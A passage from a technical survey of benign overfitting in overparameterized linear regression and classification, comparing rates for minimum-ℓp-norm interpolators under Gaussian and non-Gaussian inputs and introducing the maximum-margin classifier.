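- p lies between 1 + C′/log log d and 2, for another constant C′.

A short calculation gives both terms. For Gaussian inputs, as Barzilai and Shamir showed, the fit on the signal block approximately minimises ‖w_S‖ₚᵖ + (n/κ²)^(p/2) (σ² + the error of w_S)^(p/2), where κ is the expected dual norm of the tail. Here the signal block is one coordinate, and κ is of order √q · d^(1/q). Suppose the fit lowers the signal weight from 1 to 1 − u, for a small u. This saves about pu in the first term and adds about (p/2)(n/κ²)^(p/2)σ^(p−2)u² to the second. The best compromise is

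u = σ^(2−p) (κ²/n)^(p/2).

Squaring u and using p/q = p − 1 gives the signal term.

For the noise, the Gaussian minimax theorem replaces the input matrix by a Gaussian vector H with one entry per coordinate. The fit gives coordinate j a weight proportional to |Hⱼ|^(q−1), the same power as in the one-point example at the start. The squared length of these weights is σ²n/d times the ratio of E|g|^(2q−2) to (E|g|^q)², where g is standard Gaussian. The ratio is 1 for p = 2, 1.2 for p = 1.5, 4.2 for p = 1.2, about 70 for p = 1.1 and about 36,000 for p = 1.05. It grows like 2^q/q, which matches the form of the theorem's extra factor.

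### Rates for particular norms

Let d = n^β. The signal term is then of order n^(2β(p−1)−p) and the noise term of order n^(1−β). For p = 1.1 the exponents are as follows:

- at d = n^1.5, −0.8 for the signal and −0.5 for the noise, so the excess risk falls like n^(−0.5);
- at d = n², −0.7 and −1, so it falls like n^(−0.7);
- at d = n³, −0.5 and −2, so it falls like n^(−0.5).

Adding dimensions therefore reduces the risk only up to a point. For p = 1.1 the two terms balance at d = n^1.75, where the risk falls like n^(−0.75). Beyond that, extra coordinates reduce the noise term further, but they also reduce the ℓp norm needed to replace the true weight with many small ones. At d = n^5.5 the risk no longer goes to zero.

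The next table gives the exponent of n in the excess risk for several norms, ignoring logarithmic factors. A dash means the theorem does not guarantee vanishing error.

| p | d = n^1.5 | d = n² | d = n³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | −0.5 | −0.85 | −0.75 |
| 1.1 | −0.5 | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| 1.2 | −0.5 | −0.4 | – |
| 1.3 | −0.4 | −0.1 | – |
| 1.4 | −0.2 | – | – |

For p = 1.4 and d = n², the formula for the signal term gives an exponent of +0.2. The risk cannot grow like that, because losing the whole signal adds only 1 to it. The positive exponent means that u is no longer small. The tail can then reproduce the signal with a smaller ℓp norm than the signal coordinate can, and the fit predicts little better than always predicting zero. In general, for d = n^β, the error vanishes only if p < 2β/(2β − 1), which is 1.5 at d = n^1.5, 4/3 at d = n² and 1.2 at d = n³. This is the same condition as d <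 n^(q/2).

The minimax rate for this problem is σ² log(d)/n, an exponent of −1 in n. The ℓ1 and ℓ2 fits both have exponent 0, since the risk of the ℓ1 fit falls only logarithmically, by the result of Wang and colleagues, and the risk of the ℓ2 fit does not fall. At d = n², the exponent for the ℓp fit approaches −1 as p approaches 1. Donhauser and colleagues therefore let p shrink towards 1 like 1 + C′/log log d and describe the result as minimax up to logarithmic factors. This is slightly too strong, because the signal term exceeds 1/n by a factor of at least n^(3(p−1)), which for this p grows faster than any power of log n, although more slowly than any power of n.

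Constants also matter at realistic sizes. The table below uses the two formulas above with n = 10,000, d = 100,000,000 and σ² = 1, and an exact solution for u where u is not small. The row for p = 1 uses the corresponding calculation for the ℓ1 fit.

| p | Fitted signal weight | Signal lost | Noise absorbed | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.002 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 1.1 | 0.91 | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.015 |
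| 1.2 | 0.74 | 0.07 | 0.0004 | 0.07 |
| 1.3 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.0003 | 0.54 |
| 1.4 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.0003 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 1.00 | 0.0002 | 1.00 |

The fit with p = 1.1 has about a seventh of the risk of the ℓ1 fit. At p = 1.3 the risk is higher than that of the ℓ1 fit, so the useful range of p is narrow even with 10,000 points. The minimax rate here is about 0.002, ignoring constants, so the best of these fits has several times the risk of a good penalised method.

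### Matching the signal and tolerating the noise

A norm near ℓ1 penalizes spreading weight over many coordinates. This protects the signal, because replacing one weight of 1 would take a very large number of small weights. But it also concentrates the weights that absorb the noise, which is harmful. If |Hⱼ| is twice as large for one coordinate as for another, the ℓ2 fit gives the first coordinate twice the weight, the ℓ1.2 fit 32 times, and the ℓ1.1 fit 1,024 times. In the example with 100 million coordinates, the ℓ1.1 fit absorbs the noise about as well as if it had spread the noise evenly over 1.4 million coordinates, while the ℓ1 fit can use at most 10,000.

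Donhauser and colleagues conclude that when a model must fit noisy labels exactly, the strongest preference for the right structure is not the best one. In penalised estimation and noiseless fitting, by contrast, the ℓ1 norm does well on sparse problems.

They tested the claim on simulated data with n = 100, d = 5,000 and the same ground truth with one nonzero weight, averaging over 50 data sets. Without noise, p = 1 gave the lowest error. With σ = 1, the lowest error came at a p strictly between 1 and 2, roughly where separate estimates of the bias and variance were equal. As p moves towards 1, the bias falls and the variance rises. This resembles the classical trade-off between simple and complex models, except that every model here has the same number of weights and fits the data perfectly.

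In the noiseless half of the simulation (σ = 0), the signal weight shrinks quickly as p grows. The calculation above implies that it loses about 7% of its value at p = 1.2 and about 89% at p = 1.5. The noisy half matters because the theorem holds only for sufficiently large n, with unspecified constants, so 100 points could easily have been too few for the effect to appear.

Donhauser and colleagues do not advocate interpolating noisy data in practice and recommend regularised estimators instead. The LASSO attains the minimax rate on this problem without an intermediate norm. Their point about p is useful mainly when training ends in a perfect fit anyway.

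Penalising the ℓp norm might not help, though. Donhauser and colleagues conjecture that, when the signal term dominates, the best ℓp-penalised estimator has the same rate as the interpolator. The signal term comes from shrinking the true weight, and an explicit penalty would shrink it further. The row for p = 1.2 in the last table is such a case, since shrinkage contributes 0.07 to the risk and noise contributes almost nothing. A smaller p would reduce the risk there.

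### Why the general bound was not enough

The norm-based bound of Koehler and colleagues covers these fits, but here it gives a rate of n^(−1/4) at best. Donhauser and colleagues use the same two stages. They first bound the minimum norm of an interpolator, then bound the largest error of any interpolator within that norm. The Gaussian minimax theorem reduces each stage to a problem in two main unknowns, the error in the signal weight and the length of the tail weights. They improve the rate by tightening the bounds at both stages, in three places.

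The general argument adds the norm of w* to the norm of the noise-fitting weights, as in the earlier Euclidean example. When w* and the noise-fitting weights are on separate coordinates, the p-th powers of their norms add instead, and the proof can use this exactly when w* has only one nonzero weight.

The length of the noise vector varies between samples by a relative amount of order 1/√n. Replacing it with its typical value would introduce an error larger than the risk being measured, so Donhauser and colleagues keep the actual length in both stages of the proof, where it cancels.

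The third gain concerns the ℓq norm of the Gaussian vector H. The standard inequality allows this norm to vary by an amount of order 1 for every q. When p = 1.1 and d = 100,000,000, the norm is about 11, so the allowed variation is about 9%. A sharper result of Paouris, Valettas and Zinn shows that the true variation is on the order of 0.04%. A proof that allowed 9% variation could not establish an excess risk of 0.015.

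### More than one non-zero weight

The theorem assumes a signal with one non-zero weight, and no other signal favours norms near ℓ1 more. Donhauser and colleagues note that their use of the minimax theorem also works for signals with several non-zero weights, and even for dense signals, but that the resulting bounds would not be tight in the number of non-zero weights.

The earlier calculation suggests that a true weight of size a loses about a^(p−1) times as much as a weight of 1. If the ground truth has length 1 and s nonzero weights of equal size, the signal term grows by a factor of about s^(2−p). With p = 1.1 and s = 10 the factor is about 8, which would raise the signal lost in the table from 0.008 to about 0.06. The ℓ1.1 fit would still beat the ℓ1 fit, but by less. For p = 2 the factor is 1, because the ℓ2 fit treats all directions alike.

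Kur and Bizeul (2026), in *Minimum Norm Interpolation via the Local Theory of Banach Spaces*, prove the same rates for any bounded number of non-zero weights. For larger numbers, *Closed-form ℓ_r norm scaling with data for overparameterized linear regression* (2025) tracks how the norms of the smallest-ℓp fit change with n. For each r between 1 and p, the ℓr norm eventually levels off if r is above 2(p − 1) and keeps growing if r is below it. This describes only the weights, so it does not show how the risk depends on s.

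### Values of p close to 1

The lower limit on p, 1 + C′/log log d, approaches 1 very slowly, since log log d grows only from 2.9 at d = 10⁸ to 3.6 at d = 10¹⁶. The limit comes from the concentration of the ℓq norm. For p = 1.05, the noise term depends on values of |Hⱼ| near 6.3, which probably don't occur in 100 million Gaussian draws. The formula then overstates the noise absorbed, and a precise analysis has to account for the few largest entries.

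Donhauser and colleagues say that their argument extends to p above 1 + C log log d/log d, but the upper and lower bounds then no longer match. They also cannot determine the best p for a given n and d. When d is below n², letting p approach 1 at the rate they allow achieves the lower bound for all interpolators, up to lower-order factors. When d is larger, the p that minimises their upper bound lies outside the range they can analyse.

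Kur and Bizeul's results hold for p as small as 1 + C/log d, where C is a sufficiently large constant. They split the risk into the error of the average fit and the variance around it, averaging over the noise with the inputs held fixed. The error of the average fit is at most of order d^(2p−2)/n^p, up to logarithmic factors. For Gaussian inputs, the variance is between C₁^(1/(p−1)) · n/d and C₂^(1/(p−1)) · n/d, for constants C₁ and C₂ above 1.

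Two norms can agree up to a constant factor and still select fits of very different quality. The ℓ1 norm of a vector is at least its ℓp norm and at most d^(1−1/p) times that norm. For p = 1 + C/log d, this factor is at most e^C, which doesn't depend on d. But if d is at least n^(1+γ) for some fixed γ > 0 and C is large enough, the variance of the ℓp fit falls like a power of n, while that of the ℓ1 fit falls only like 1/log(d/n). At p = 1.1 and d = 100,000,000, the ratio between the norms is at most about 5.3, but the excess risks of the two fits differ by a factor of about seven. Bounds that determine the norm of a fit only up to a constant factor are too loose to show this difference.

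### 2-uniform convexity in place of Gaussian inputs

Donhauser and colleagues expected that dropping the Gaussian assumption would require new tools, because their proof relies on the minimax theorem. *Minimum Norm Interpolation Meets The Local Theory of Banach Spaces* (Kur, Abdalla and colleagues, 2024) uses a geometric property of the norm instead of that theorem. Kur and Bizeul's paper is an extended version of this work.

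A norm is 2-uniformly convex with constant t > 0 if, for all vectors f and g,

‖(f + g)/2‖² + t‖(f − g)/2‖² ≤ (‖f‖² + ‖g‖²)/2.

Under this inequality, the midpoint of two vectors that are far apart must be noticeably shorter than they are. For the ℓ2 norm, it holds with equality at t = 1, which is the parallelogram law. For the ℓp norm with p between 1 and 2, it holds with t = p − 1 in every dimension. The ℓ1 norm does not have this property, because (1, 0), (0, 1), half their sum and half their difference all have ℓ1 norm 1, which forces t to be zero. In the ℓ1.1 norm, the two vectors still have norm 1, but half their sum has norm 0.94.

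The property limits how much the noise can distort the fit on average, by the following argument:

1. Draw a noise vector ξ, and let w₊ and w₋ be the smallest fits when the noise is ξ and when it is −ξ. For symmetric noise, the two cases are equally likely.
2. Half the difference, (w₊ − w₋)/2, fits the pure noise ξ, so its norm is at least N, the smallest norm of any fit of ξ. Half the sum, (w₊ + w₋)/2, fits the noiseless labels.
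3. By 2-uniform convexity, the average of ‖w₊‖² and ‖w₋‖² is at least N² + t‖(w₊ + w₋)/2‖².
4. Adding w* to the smallest fit of ξ gives a fit of the noisy labels, so neither w₊ nor w₋ has norm above N + ‖w*‖.

Together these give t‖(w₊ + w₋)/2‖² ≤ 2N‖w*‖ + ‖w*‖². Each noisy fit has a norm of about N, but their average has a norm of order only √(N/t). The average fit also agrees with w* at every training point. Two weight vectors of moderate norm that agree at all training points must give similar predictions at most new inputs, provided the inputs are not too degenerate. The error of the average fit is therefore at most of order κ/(t√n), in the notation above.

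Steps 1 to 4 do not use the distribution of the inputs, but they give a weaker rate. For p = 1.1 and d = n², the bound falls like n^(−0.32), compared with n^(−0.7) in the theorem of Donhauser and colleagues. Kur and Bizeul recover the faster rate, up to logarithmic factors, when the input coordinates are independent and identically distributed, symmetric around zero, and have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. Random signs meet these conditions.

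For Gaussian inputs, only part of the argument needs 2-uniform convexity. The smallest norm needed to fit a residual vector then depends only on the vector's Euclidean length, so adding a lost piece of signal to the noise always increases it, whichever norm is used. Kur and Bizeul use 2-uniform convexity to show this increase for other inputs. Even for Gaussian inputs, they need it to control errors in directions other than that of the signal. They conjecture that a weaker condition, which holds only on average over many vectors, would be enough if the unit ball of the norm has a suitably regular shape.

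The variance needs a separate argument that relies on the ℓp norm. Kur and Bizeul sort the weights by size and divide them into blocks, each twice as long as the one before. If a block of large weights held too much of the noise, the remaining columns could reproduce its output with a smaller ℓp norm, so the fit would not have the minimum norm. This limits the squared length of every block, and adding up these limits bounds the variance.

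For a fixed p and non-Gaussian inputs from the class above, the variance is again of order n/d once d exceeds n by enough logarithmic factors. As p approaches 1, the bound worsens sooner than it does for Gaussian inputs, so p − 1 must be somewhat larger, of order log log log d/log log d, to lose only logarithmic factors. This does not conflict with the failure of the ℓ1 fit on random-sign inputs, which requires p = 1 and a dimension exponential in n.

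The 2026 version also corrects the 2024 proof of the variance bound. Kur and Bizeul credit Almut Rödder with finding several inaccuracies in the original proof, which also assumed a small-ball condition like the one discussed earlier for the ℓ2 fit. The new proof is simpler and doesn't need this condition, so the result for non-Gaussian inputs depends on the later paper.

Both papers still assume that all coordinates have the same variance, and the limits on p in this section depend on that assumption. At d = n², isotropic inputs rule out every p above 4/3, because that many irrelevant coordinates of equal variance can reproduce the signal with too small an ℓp norm. If the irrelevant coordinates have much smaller variance than the signal coordinate, κ falls, and larger values of p become usable. Adamczak and colleagues, and Barzilai and Shamir, drop the equal-variance and Gaussian assumptions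 at once, for every fixed p above 1.

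## Regression in ℓp norms when the inputs are not Gaussian

For Gaussian inputs, the norm the noise-fitting coordinates need to fit a vector of residuals depends only on the vector's Euclidean length. Random-sign inputs can break this rule for the ℓ1 norm. Two papers from autumn 2026 show that for every p above 1 the rule still holds approximately for a wide range of inputs, as long as the noise-fitting block is large enough compared with n. Barzilai and Shamir cover 1 < p ≤ ∞, and Adamczak and colleagues cover 1 < p < ∞.

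### A condition with two halves

Barzilai and Shamir assume that the input coordinates are independent with mean zero and tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, and they assume the same of the noise. Let S be the set of signal coordinates, N the set of noise-fitting coordinates, and |S| and |N| their sizes. Suppose for now that every coordinate in N has variance a² and that the ground truth puts no weight on N. If |S| is much smaller than n, the minimum-ℓp-norm interpolator is consistent when

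a²|N|^(2/q)|S|^max(2/p−1, 0) ≪ n ≪ |N|^min(2/q, 1),

where ≪ means that the ratio goes to zero as n grows, with some room for logarithmic factors.

The left half protects the signal. Apart from the factor in |S|, it is the familiar requirement that κ² be small compared with n, since κ, the expected dual norm of the noise-fitting block, is about a|N|^(1/q). The right half ensures that the noise-fitting block is large enough to fit n noisy labels.

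The table applies the condition, ignoring constants, to the running example with n = 100, five signal coordinates of variance 1 and a million others of variance 0.00001.

| Norm minimised | Left side | Right side | Does n = 100 lie well between them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1.1 | 0.0005 | 12 | no, n is above the right side |
| ℓ1.5 | 0.17 | 10,000 | yes, comfortably |
| ℓ2 | 10 | 1,000,000 | yes, but only by a factor of 10 on the left |
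| ℓ4 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | no, n is below the left side |
| ℓ∞ | 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 | no, n is below the left side |

The required spectrum therefore depends on the norm. With a million noise-fitting coordinates, the variance of each must be well below 10⁻¹⁰ for the ℓ∞ norm, but only well below 0.006 for the ℓ1.5 norm. The ℓ1.1 norm allows far more variance than either, but it requires many more than 10¹¹ coordinates.

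The condition is only sufficient, so its failure does not prove that overfitting does harm. Overfitting is harmful at p = 4 and p = ∞, where the fits to Gaussian inputs reduce a signal weight of 1 to 0.07 and 0.006 respectively. At p = 1.1 it does almost no harm, because the fit hardly shrinks the signal and the Gaussian calculation for the noise absorbed, which does not depend on a, gives only about 0.007σ² for a million coordinates.

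For isotropic inputs and a fixed p above 1, the right half of the condition can be stricter than necessary. With p = 1.1 and d = n², the right side is n^(4/11), far below n, yet the results of Donhauser and colleagues and of Kur and Bizeul imply that the excess risk for a sparse signal falls roughly like n^(−0.7). Barzilai and Shamir argue that the right half's growing strictness as p approaches 1 is not an artefact of their analysis, because benign overfitting can fail at p = 1, but their counterexample covers only p = 1.

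The theorem also gives a rate, but it is slow. The bound on the excess risk contains a constant times the fourth root of (r_S + log(n/δ))/n, where r_S is the total variance of the signal block divided by its largest variance and δ is the allowed failure probability. For five signal coordinates, a million data points and δ = 0.01, this fourth root is about 0.07, whereas least squares on the same five coordinates has an excess risk of about 0.000005σ².

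### Why the Euclidean length still sets the cost

The proof starts from the same dual problem as the Gaussian argument. The smallest norm needed to fit a residual vector z equals the largest ⟨z, λ⟩ over all weight vectors λ for which the λ-weighted sum of the noise-fitting parts of the inputs has dual norm at most 1. For Gaussian inputs, the set of allowed λ is nearly a Euclidean ball.

With other inputs the allowed set is not round. Take random signs and p = 1.5, so q = 3. If all the weight of λ is on one training point, the combination is a single input, whose ℓ3 norm is exactly a|N|^(1/3). If λ has the same length but is spread evenly over 100 points, each coordinate of the combination is a sum of 100 small random terms and is nearly Gaussian, so the ℓ3 norm is about 17% larger. The allowed set therefore extends about 17% further towards a single training point than in a direction that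 involves all of them. For p = 1.1 it extends about twice as far, and for p = ∞ about 20% less far. In the random-sign counterexample for ℓ1 the corresponding factor is √n.

Barzilai and Shamir show in three steps that these distortions hardly affect the cost when p is above 1.

1. They call λ flat if its largest entry is much smaller than its Euclidean length. By a quantitative central limit theorem, the expected dual norm of the combination is κ‖λ‖₂ for flat λ, where κ is the value for Gaussian inputs of the same variance. The relative error is at most of order |N|^(−1/(2q)) plus the ratio of λ's largest entry to its length.
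2. They show that the dual norm is close to its expectation for all λ at once. Ignoring logarithms, the relative error is of order √(n/|N|) + n^(q/2)/|N| + |N|^(−1/(2q)), and it is small only if n is well below |N|^min(2/q, 1). In the running example the middle term is 0.001 for p = 1.5 and 100,000 for p = 1.1.
3. They show that some flat λ is nearly optimal. The residuals contain independent noise, so their largest entry is only of order σ√(log n), while their length is of order σ√n. Now delete every entry of λ that exceeds a threshold τ. Because the inputs are independent with mean zero, deleting entries cannot increase the expected dual norm, so the shortened λ remains allowed after a slight rescaling. The deletion lowers ⟨z, λ⟩ by a fraction of about √(log n/n)/τ.

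A small τ improves the central limit approximation but deletes more of λ. The two errors balance at τ of about n^(−1/4), which gives the fourth root in the bound. An optimal λ may well use the distorted directions, but this improves the objective only slightly, because no single residual is large enough for a large entry to help much.

From here the argument follows the Gaussian one. The ℓp norm that the remaining weights need to fit z is close to ‖z‖₂/κ, so the fit on the signal block is close to least squares, and the remaining weights have an ℓp norm of about σ√n/κ. The proof converts that norm into excess risk using the fact that, for p below 2, the ℓ2 norm is at most the ℓp norm. The two are equal only if a single coordinate carries all the weight, and the actual fit spreads its weight widely, so the bound is loose. In the running example, ignoring constants, the bound on the noise absorbed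 is 0.01σ² for p = 1.5 and 8σ² for p = 1.1, while the Gaussian calculation gives about 0.0001σ² and 0.007σ².

### The ℓ∞ norm

The constant in the theorem does not grow with p, so the result includes the ℓ∞ norm, which Adam and sign descent favour in classification. For this norm, q = 1 and the left half of the condition requires a|N| ≪ √n. The standard deviations of the noise-fitting coordinates must therefore add up to much less than √n, whereas for the ℓ2 norm their variances must add up to much less than n. The number of signal coordinates does not matter here.

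A rough calculation for Gaussian inputs shows why the sum of standard deviations matters. Nearly all weights in the noise-fitting block end up with the same absolute value c, because raising one weight to the level of the others does not increase the norm. Together they can change a prediction by up to c times the dual norm κ, so fitting the noise requires c ≈ σ√n/κ. These nearly equal weights spread the noise about as widely as possible and add only about (π/2)σ²n/|N| to the excess risk, or 0.00016σ² in the running example.

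The same value c also determines how much of the signal the fit keeps, because a signal weight increases the ℓ∞ norm only if its absolute value exceeds c. In the running example c is below 0.01, so the fit loses almost all of a signal weight of 1. With a variance of 10⁻¹³ in each noise-fitting coordinate, c is about 40σ, and the fit does not shrink any signal weight up to that size.

### Estimation and noise absorption

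Adamczak and colleagues reach similar conclusions by a different method, with weaker assumptions on the data. In one of their settings, the input coordinates are independent and need slightly more than max(4, 2q) finite moments, which is about 4 for p ≥ 2, 6 for p = 1.5 and 22 for p = 1.1. The noise needs only four finite moments.

Let λⱼ be the variance of coordinate j. The expected dual norm κ of the noise-fitting block is (∑_{j∈N} λⱼ^(q/2))^(1/q), up to a constant that depends on p. The theorem uses two effective ranks from Koehler and colleagues. The first, r, is κ² divided by the largest variance that weights of norm 1 on N can produce. The second, R, is (∑_{j∈N} λⱼ^(q/2))² / ∑_{j∈N} λⱼ^q for an ℓp norm, up to constants. The rank r is at most a constant times R. If all variances in N are equal, r is of order |N|^min(2/q, 1), the right side of the condition above, and R is of order |N|.

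The sample size must lie in a window, C|S| ≤ n ≤ c·r, for constants C and c that depend on p and the moments. For 1 < p ≤ 2 and bounded noise variance, the minimum-ℓp-norm interpolator is then consistent if |S| goes to infinity and four conditions hold:

- |S|/n → 0, so that there are few signal weights to estimate;
- ‖w*_S‖ₚ κ/√n → 0, so that the fit does not shrink the signal;
- ‖Σ_N^(1/2) w*_N‖₂ → 0, so that the ground truth contributes almost nothing through the noise-fitting coordinates;
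- σ²n/R → 0, so that the noise spreads over many coordinates.

For p above 2, the window and the first two conditions become stricter by powers of log |N|. The requirement that |S| go to infinity is harmless even when only five coordinates carry the signal, because the split is used only in the analysis and S may include a slowly growing number of irrelevant coordinates.

The proof bounds the error on S (the estimation part) separately from the error on N (the noise-absorption part). On S, the fitted weights minimise the sum of two terms: the p-th power of their own ℓp norm, and the p-th power of the smallest ℓp norm with which N can fit the remaining residuals. The proof replaces the second term using a theorem of Dvoretzky–Milman type, which Lecué and Shang applied to the ℓ2 norm. The vectors λ allowed in the dual problem form a random n-dimensional section of the ℓq ball. This section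 is nearly round as long as n is at most of order r. Ignoring constants, random sections of the ℓ3 ball in a million dimensions are nearly round up to dimension 10,000, but those of the ℓ11 ball only up to about 12.

Inside the window, the cost of fitting the residuals is therefore their Euclidean length divided by κ, up to a constant factor. The weights on S then behave like the minimiser of

‖y − X_S w_S‖₂ᵖ + κᵖ‖w_S‖ₚᵖ,

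which for p = 2 is ridge regression with penalty κ², as in the earlier Euclidean analysis.

Barzilai and Shamir need a nearly exact ball because their proof compares the norms of candidate fits, and a constant factor of uncertainty would invalidate that comparison. Adamczak and colleagues instead study the pull on the signal weights at the ground truth, which is proportional to the inner products between the signal columns and the optimal dual vector λ for the noise. Because λ depends only on the noise and the inputs on N, it is independent of the signal columns, and the inner products have a total size of order √|S| times the length of λ. If λ depended on the signal columns, the total could be of order √n times that length. With the smaller total, the estimation error for 1 < p ≤ 2 is of order σ²|S|/n, as in ordinary least squares, apart from the shrinkage of the signal.

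The bound weakens as p grows, because its estimation error term is (|S|/n)^(1/(p−1)). With five signal coordinates and a million data points, this term is 0.000005 for p = 2 but 0.017 for p = 4. In the Gaussian calculation, the fit on S is close to least squares for every p, which suggests that the weaker rate comes from the proof.

The noise-absorption term has two versions. The quick one multiplies the norm of the weights on N by the largest standard deviation that a unit of norm can produce, which gives σ²n/r. The refined one uses the independence of the coordinates to replace r with R. With a million equal variances and p = 1.5, this makes the term about 100 times smaller, but the guarantee holds with a lower probability.

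### Spectra that suit one norm and not another

For p ≤ 2, κ² equals r times the largest variance in N. Since r must be at least n/c in the window, the second condition can hold for a signal of fixed size only if the largest variance in N goes to zero, which rules out isotropic inputs. This is consistent with the positive results of Donhauser and colleagues for isotropic inputs, which concern sample sizes above r, where the ℓp norm can still be used to distinguish a sparse signal from a spread-out one.

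Adamczak and colleagues find that when the variances follow a power law, i^(−α) for i up to d, their conditions can hold for 1 < p ≤ 2 only if α is at most 2(p − 1)/p. This limit is 1 for p = 2, 0.67 for p = 1.5 and 0.18 for p = 1.1, so the conditions require a flatter spectrum as the norm gets closer to ℓ1. When α is below half the limit, a number of coordinates polynomial in n is enough.

Take α = 0.2. For the ℓ2 norm, overfitting is benign if d grows faster than n and slower than n^1.25. For the ℓ1.5 norm and a signal on the first few coordinates, the conditions of Adamczak and colleagues hold if d lies between about n^1.71 and n^2.14. The upper limits come from the signal, which the ℓ1.5 norm preserves in higher dimensions than the ℓ2 norm does. The lower limit of n^1.71 comes from the requirement n ≤ c·r. The conditions of Koehler and colleagues for Gaussian inputs have no such requirement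 and allow any d between n and n^2.14. The guaranteed rate for the ℓ1.5 norm is also slow, because the excess risk bound falls no faster than about n^(−0.09) for any choice of d.

### The two results beside the Gaussian theorem

| | Norms | Inputs | Label noise | Condition for absorbing the noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koehler and colleagues | any | Gaussian, any covariance | Gaussian, or somewhat more general | r → ∞ and n ≪ R |
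| Barzilai and Shamir | ℓp with 1 < p ≤ ∞, and others that meet two extra conditions | independent coordinates, tails no heavier than a Gaussian's | tails no heavier than a Gaussian's | n ≪ r |
| Adamczak and colleagues | ℓp with 1 < p < ∞ | independent coordinates with slightly more than max(4, 2q) moments | four moments | n ≤ c·r and n ≪ R |

For p = 2 the three conditions on the noise are nearly the same, because the split into S and N already requires r to exceed n. They differ most for p close to 1, where r can be far smaller than R. In the running example with p = 1.1, r is about 12 and R is about a million, so the noise easily satisfies the Gaussian theorem's condition but violates those of the other two theorems.

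Adamczak and colleagues' condition on the signal matches or improves on that of the Gaussian theorem, since it involves only the norm of the ground truth on S. Barzilai and Shamir's condition has the extra factor |S|^(2/p−1) when p is below 2, because their proof allows for an error in the signal weights that is small in Euclidean length but spread over all of S. Such an error can have a large ℓp norm. With five signal coordinates, the factor is 1.7 for p = 1.5 and 3.7 for p = 1.1. It matters more when the signal block grows with n.

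The theorem of Barzilai and Shamir assumes equal variances in N only for simplicity. Their general theorem allows unequal variances, a ground truth with small weights on N, and norms other than ℓp. It requires two extra conditions, which are steps 1 and 2 of the proof stated for the dual of the chosen norm. Barzilai and Shamir verify these conditions only for ℓp norms. For an arbitrary norm, verifying step 2 is a difficult geometric problem even when the inputs are Gaussian.

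Both papers assume some independence. Adamczak and colleagues give a second version that permits dependence within S and within N, if the inputs satisfy a strong concentration property and the two blocks are independent of each other. Rotating the coordinates can make them uncorrelated without changing the ℓ2 norm, but it changes every other ℓp norm, so correlated inputs are a separate problem when p is not 2.

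In Barzilai and Shamir's experiment with cosine features, the ℓ1 fit predicted much worse than the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ fits. None of these theorems applies to the experiment, because its input coordinates are all functions of the same random number. The ranking still agrees with the theory, in which fits with p > 1 do better than the ℓ1 fit when the inputs are not Gaussian. The experiment does not test the condition on n, because the variances fall like 1/j² and no block of them is similar in size.

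### Where the ℓ1 proof needs Gaussian inputs

For p above 1, the allowed set only needs to be round up to a constant factor. That is not enough for the sharp ℓ1 result, as a new proof by Kur and Pathak shows. They study a random polytope instead of using the Gaussian minimax theorem, and recover the rate σ²/log(d/n) for isotropic Gaussian inputs and a sparse ground truth.

The d columns of the input matrix and their negatives are points in n dimensions, and their convex hull is a polytope. This polytope contains exactly the vectors that weights of ℓ1 norm 1 can produce at the training points. The smallest ℓ1 norm that fits a noise vector is the factor by which the polytope must be scaled for its surface to reach that vector. The vector then lies on a facet with n corners, and its position on the facet determines the n non-zero weights.

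With σ = 1, the noise vector has length about √n, and the squared inflation factor is about n/(2 log(d/n)). A typical point on a facet is a mixture of the facet's n corners, with weights that behave like independent exponential random variables rescaled to sum to 1. The squares of these weights sum to about 2/n, twice the value for an even mixture. Multiplying this sum by the squared inflation factor gives an excess risk of about 1/log(d/n).

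Making this precise requires knowing what a typical facet looks like. Kur and Pathak use an exact formula for the facets of Gaussian polytopes, published by Fleury in 2012, which describes facets that are typical by volume. To apply this description to the facet that the noise vector hits, the proof needs an estimate of the inflation factor that is accurate to within a factor tending to 1 as d/n grows. Volume in n dimensions scales as the n-th power of length, so an error of a constant factor C in the inflation becomes a factor of Cⁿ in volume, which can outweigh the exponentially small share of atypical facets.

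The sharpest form of Dvoretzky's theorem is precise enough, but only for distributions that look the same in every direction. For other inputs with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, Kur and Pathak can control the relevant quantity only up to a constant factor. Their method then gives an excess risk of order σ², which does not go to zero. Wang and colleagues' conjecture that the logarithmic rate holds for a broader class of inputs when d is not exponentially large in n therefore remains open.

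## The maximum-margin classifier in the Euclidean norm

In the ℓ2 regression examples, much of the excess risk came from shrinking the signal. Shrinkage matters less in classification, because rescaling the weights doesn't change the sign of any prediction. A prediction still has the right sign if the surviving signal exceeds the random output of the weights that fit the noise. The maximum-ℓ2-margin classifier can therefore overfit benignly on data where the minimum-ℓ2-norm regression fit is barely better than predicting zero.

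### Survival and contamination

Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues (2020), in *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes*, made this comparison exact for Gaussian inputs with independent coordinates. The clean label is the sign of a single coordinate. Let U be that coordinate rescaled to variance 1. On a new input, the output of any fitted weight vector has the form

survival · U + contamination · V,

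where V is a standard Gaussian variable independent of U. Survival is the fitted weight on the signal coordinate divided by its true weight. Contamination is the standard deviation of the output that all the other coordinates add. The two tasks then have different errors:

- regression has excess risk (1 − survival)² + contamination²;
- classification gets the sign wrong with probability 1/2 − arctan(survival/contamination)/π.

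The second formula holds because V/U follows a Cauchy distribution and the sign is wrong exactly when V/U is below −survival/contamination. With a survival of 0.1 and a contamination of 0.01, the classifier misclassifies 1/2 − arctan(10)/π of new inputs, or about 3%. A regression fit with the same survival and contamination loses 81% of the signal's variance.

The classification formula gives the rate at which the classifier disagrees with the clean label. If noise flips each label with probability ν, the excess risk is 1 − 2ν times this rate. Fitting signs instead of real-valued labels multiplies the survival by √(2/π), about 0.80, and label noise multiplies it by another 1 − 2ν. Neither factor is zero, so neither affects whether the error vanishes as n grows.

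For example, suppose the small coordinates in the earlier data, with 100 points, five coordinates of variance 1 and a million small ones, each have variance 0.001 instead of 0.00001. The total variance of the tail is then 1,000, which acts as a ridge penalty ten times the number of points. A regression fit shrinks a signal weight of 1 to 100/1,100 and loses 83% of the signal's variance. If the labels are the signs of that signal, a rough calculation gives a survival of about 0.07 and a contamination of about 0.02 for the minimum-norm fit, which then gets the sign wrong on about 9% of new inputs.

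### When every training point is a support vector

The maximum-margin classifier has no closed-form expression in general. Its support vectors are the training points where yᵢ⟨xᵢ, w⟩ equals 1, the smallest value allowed. If every point is a support vector, the classifier fits the labels ±1 exactly, so it equals the minimum-norm interpolator.

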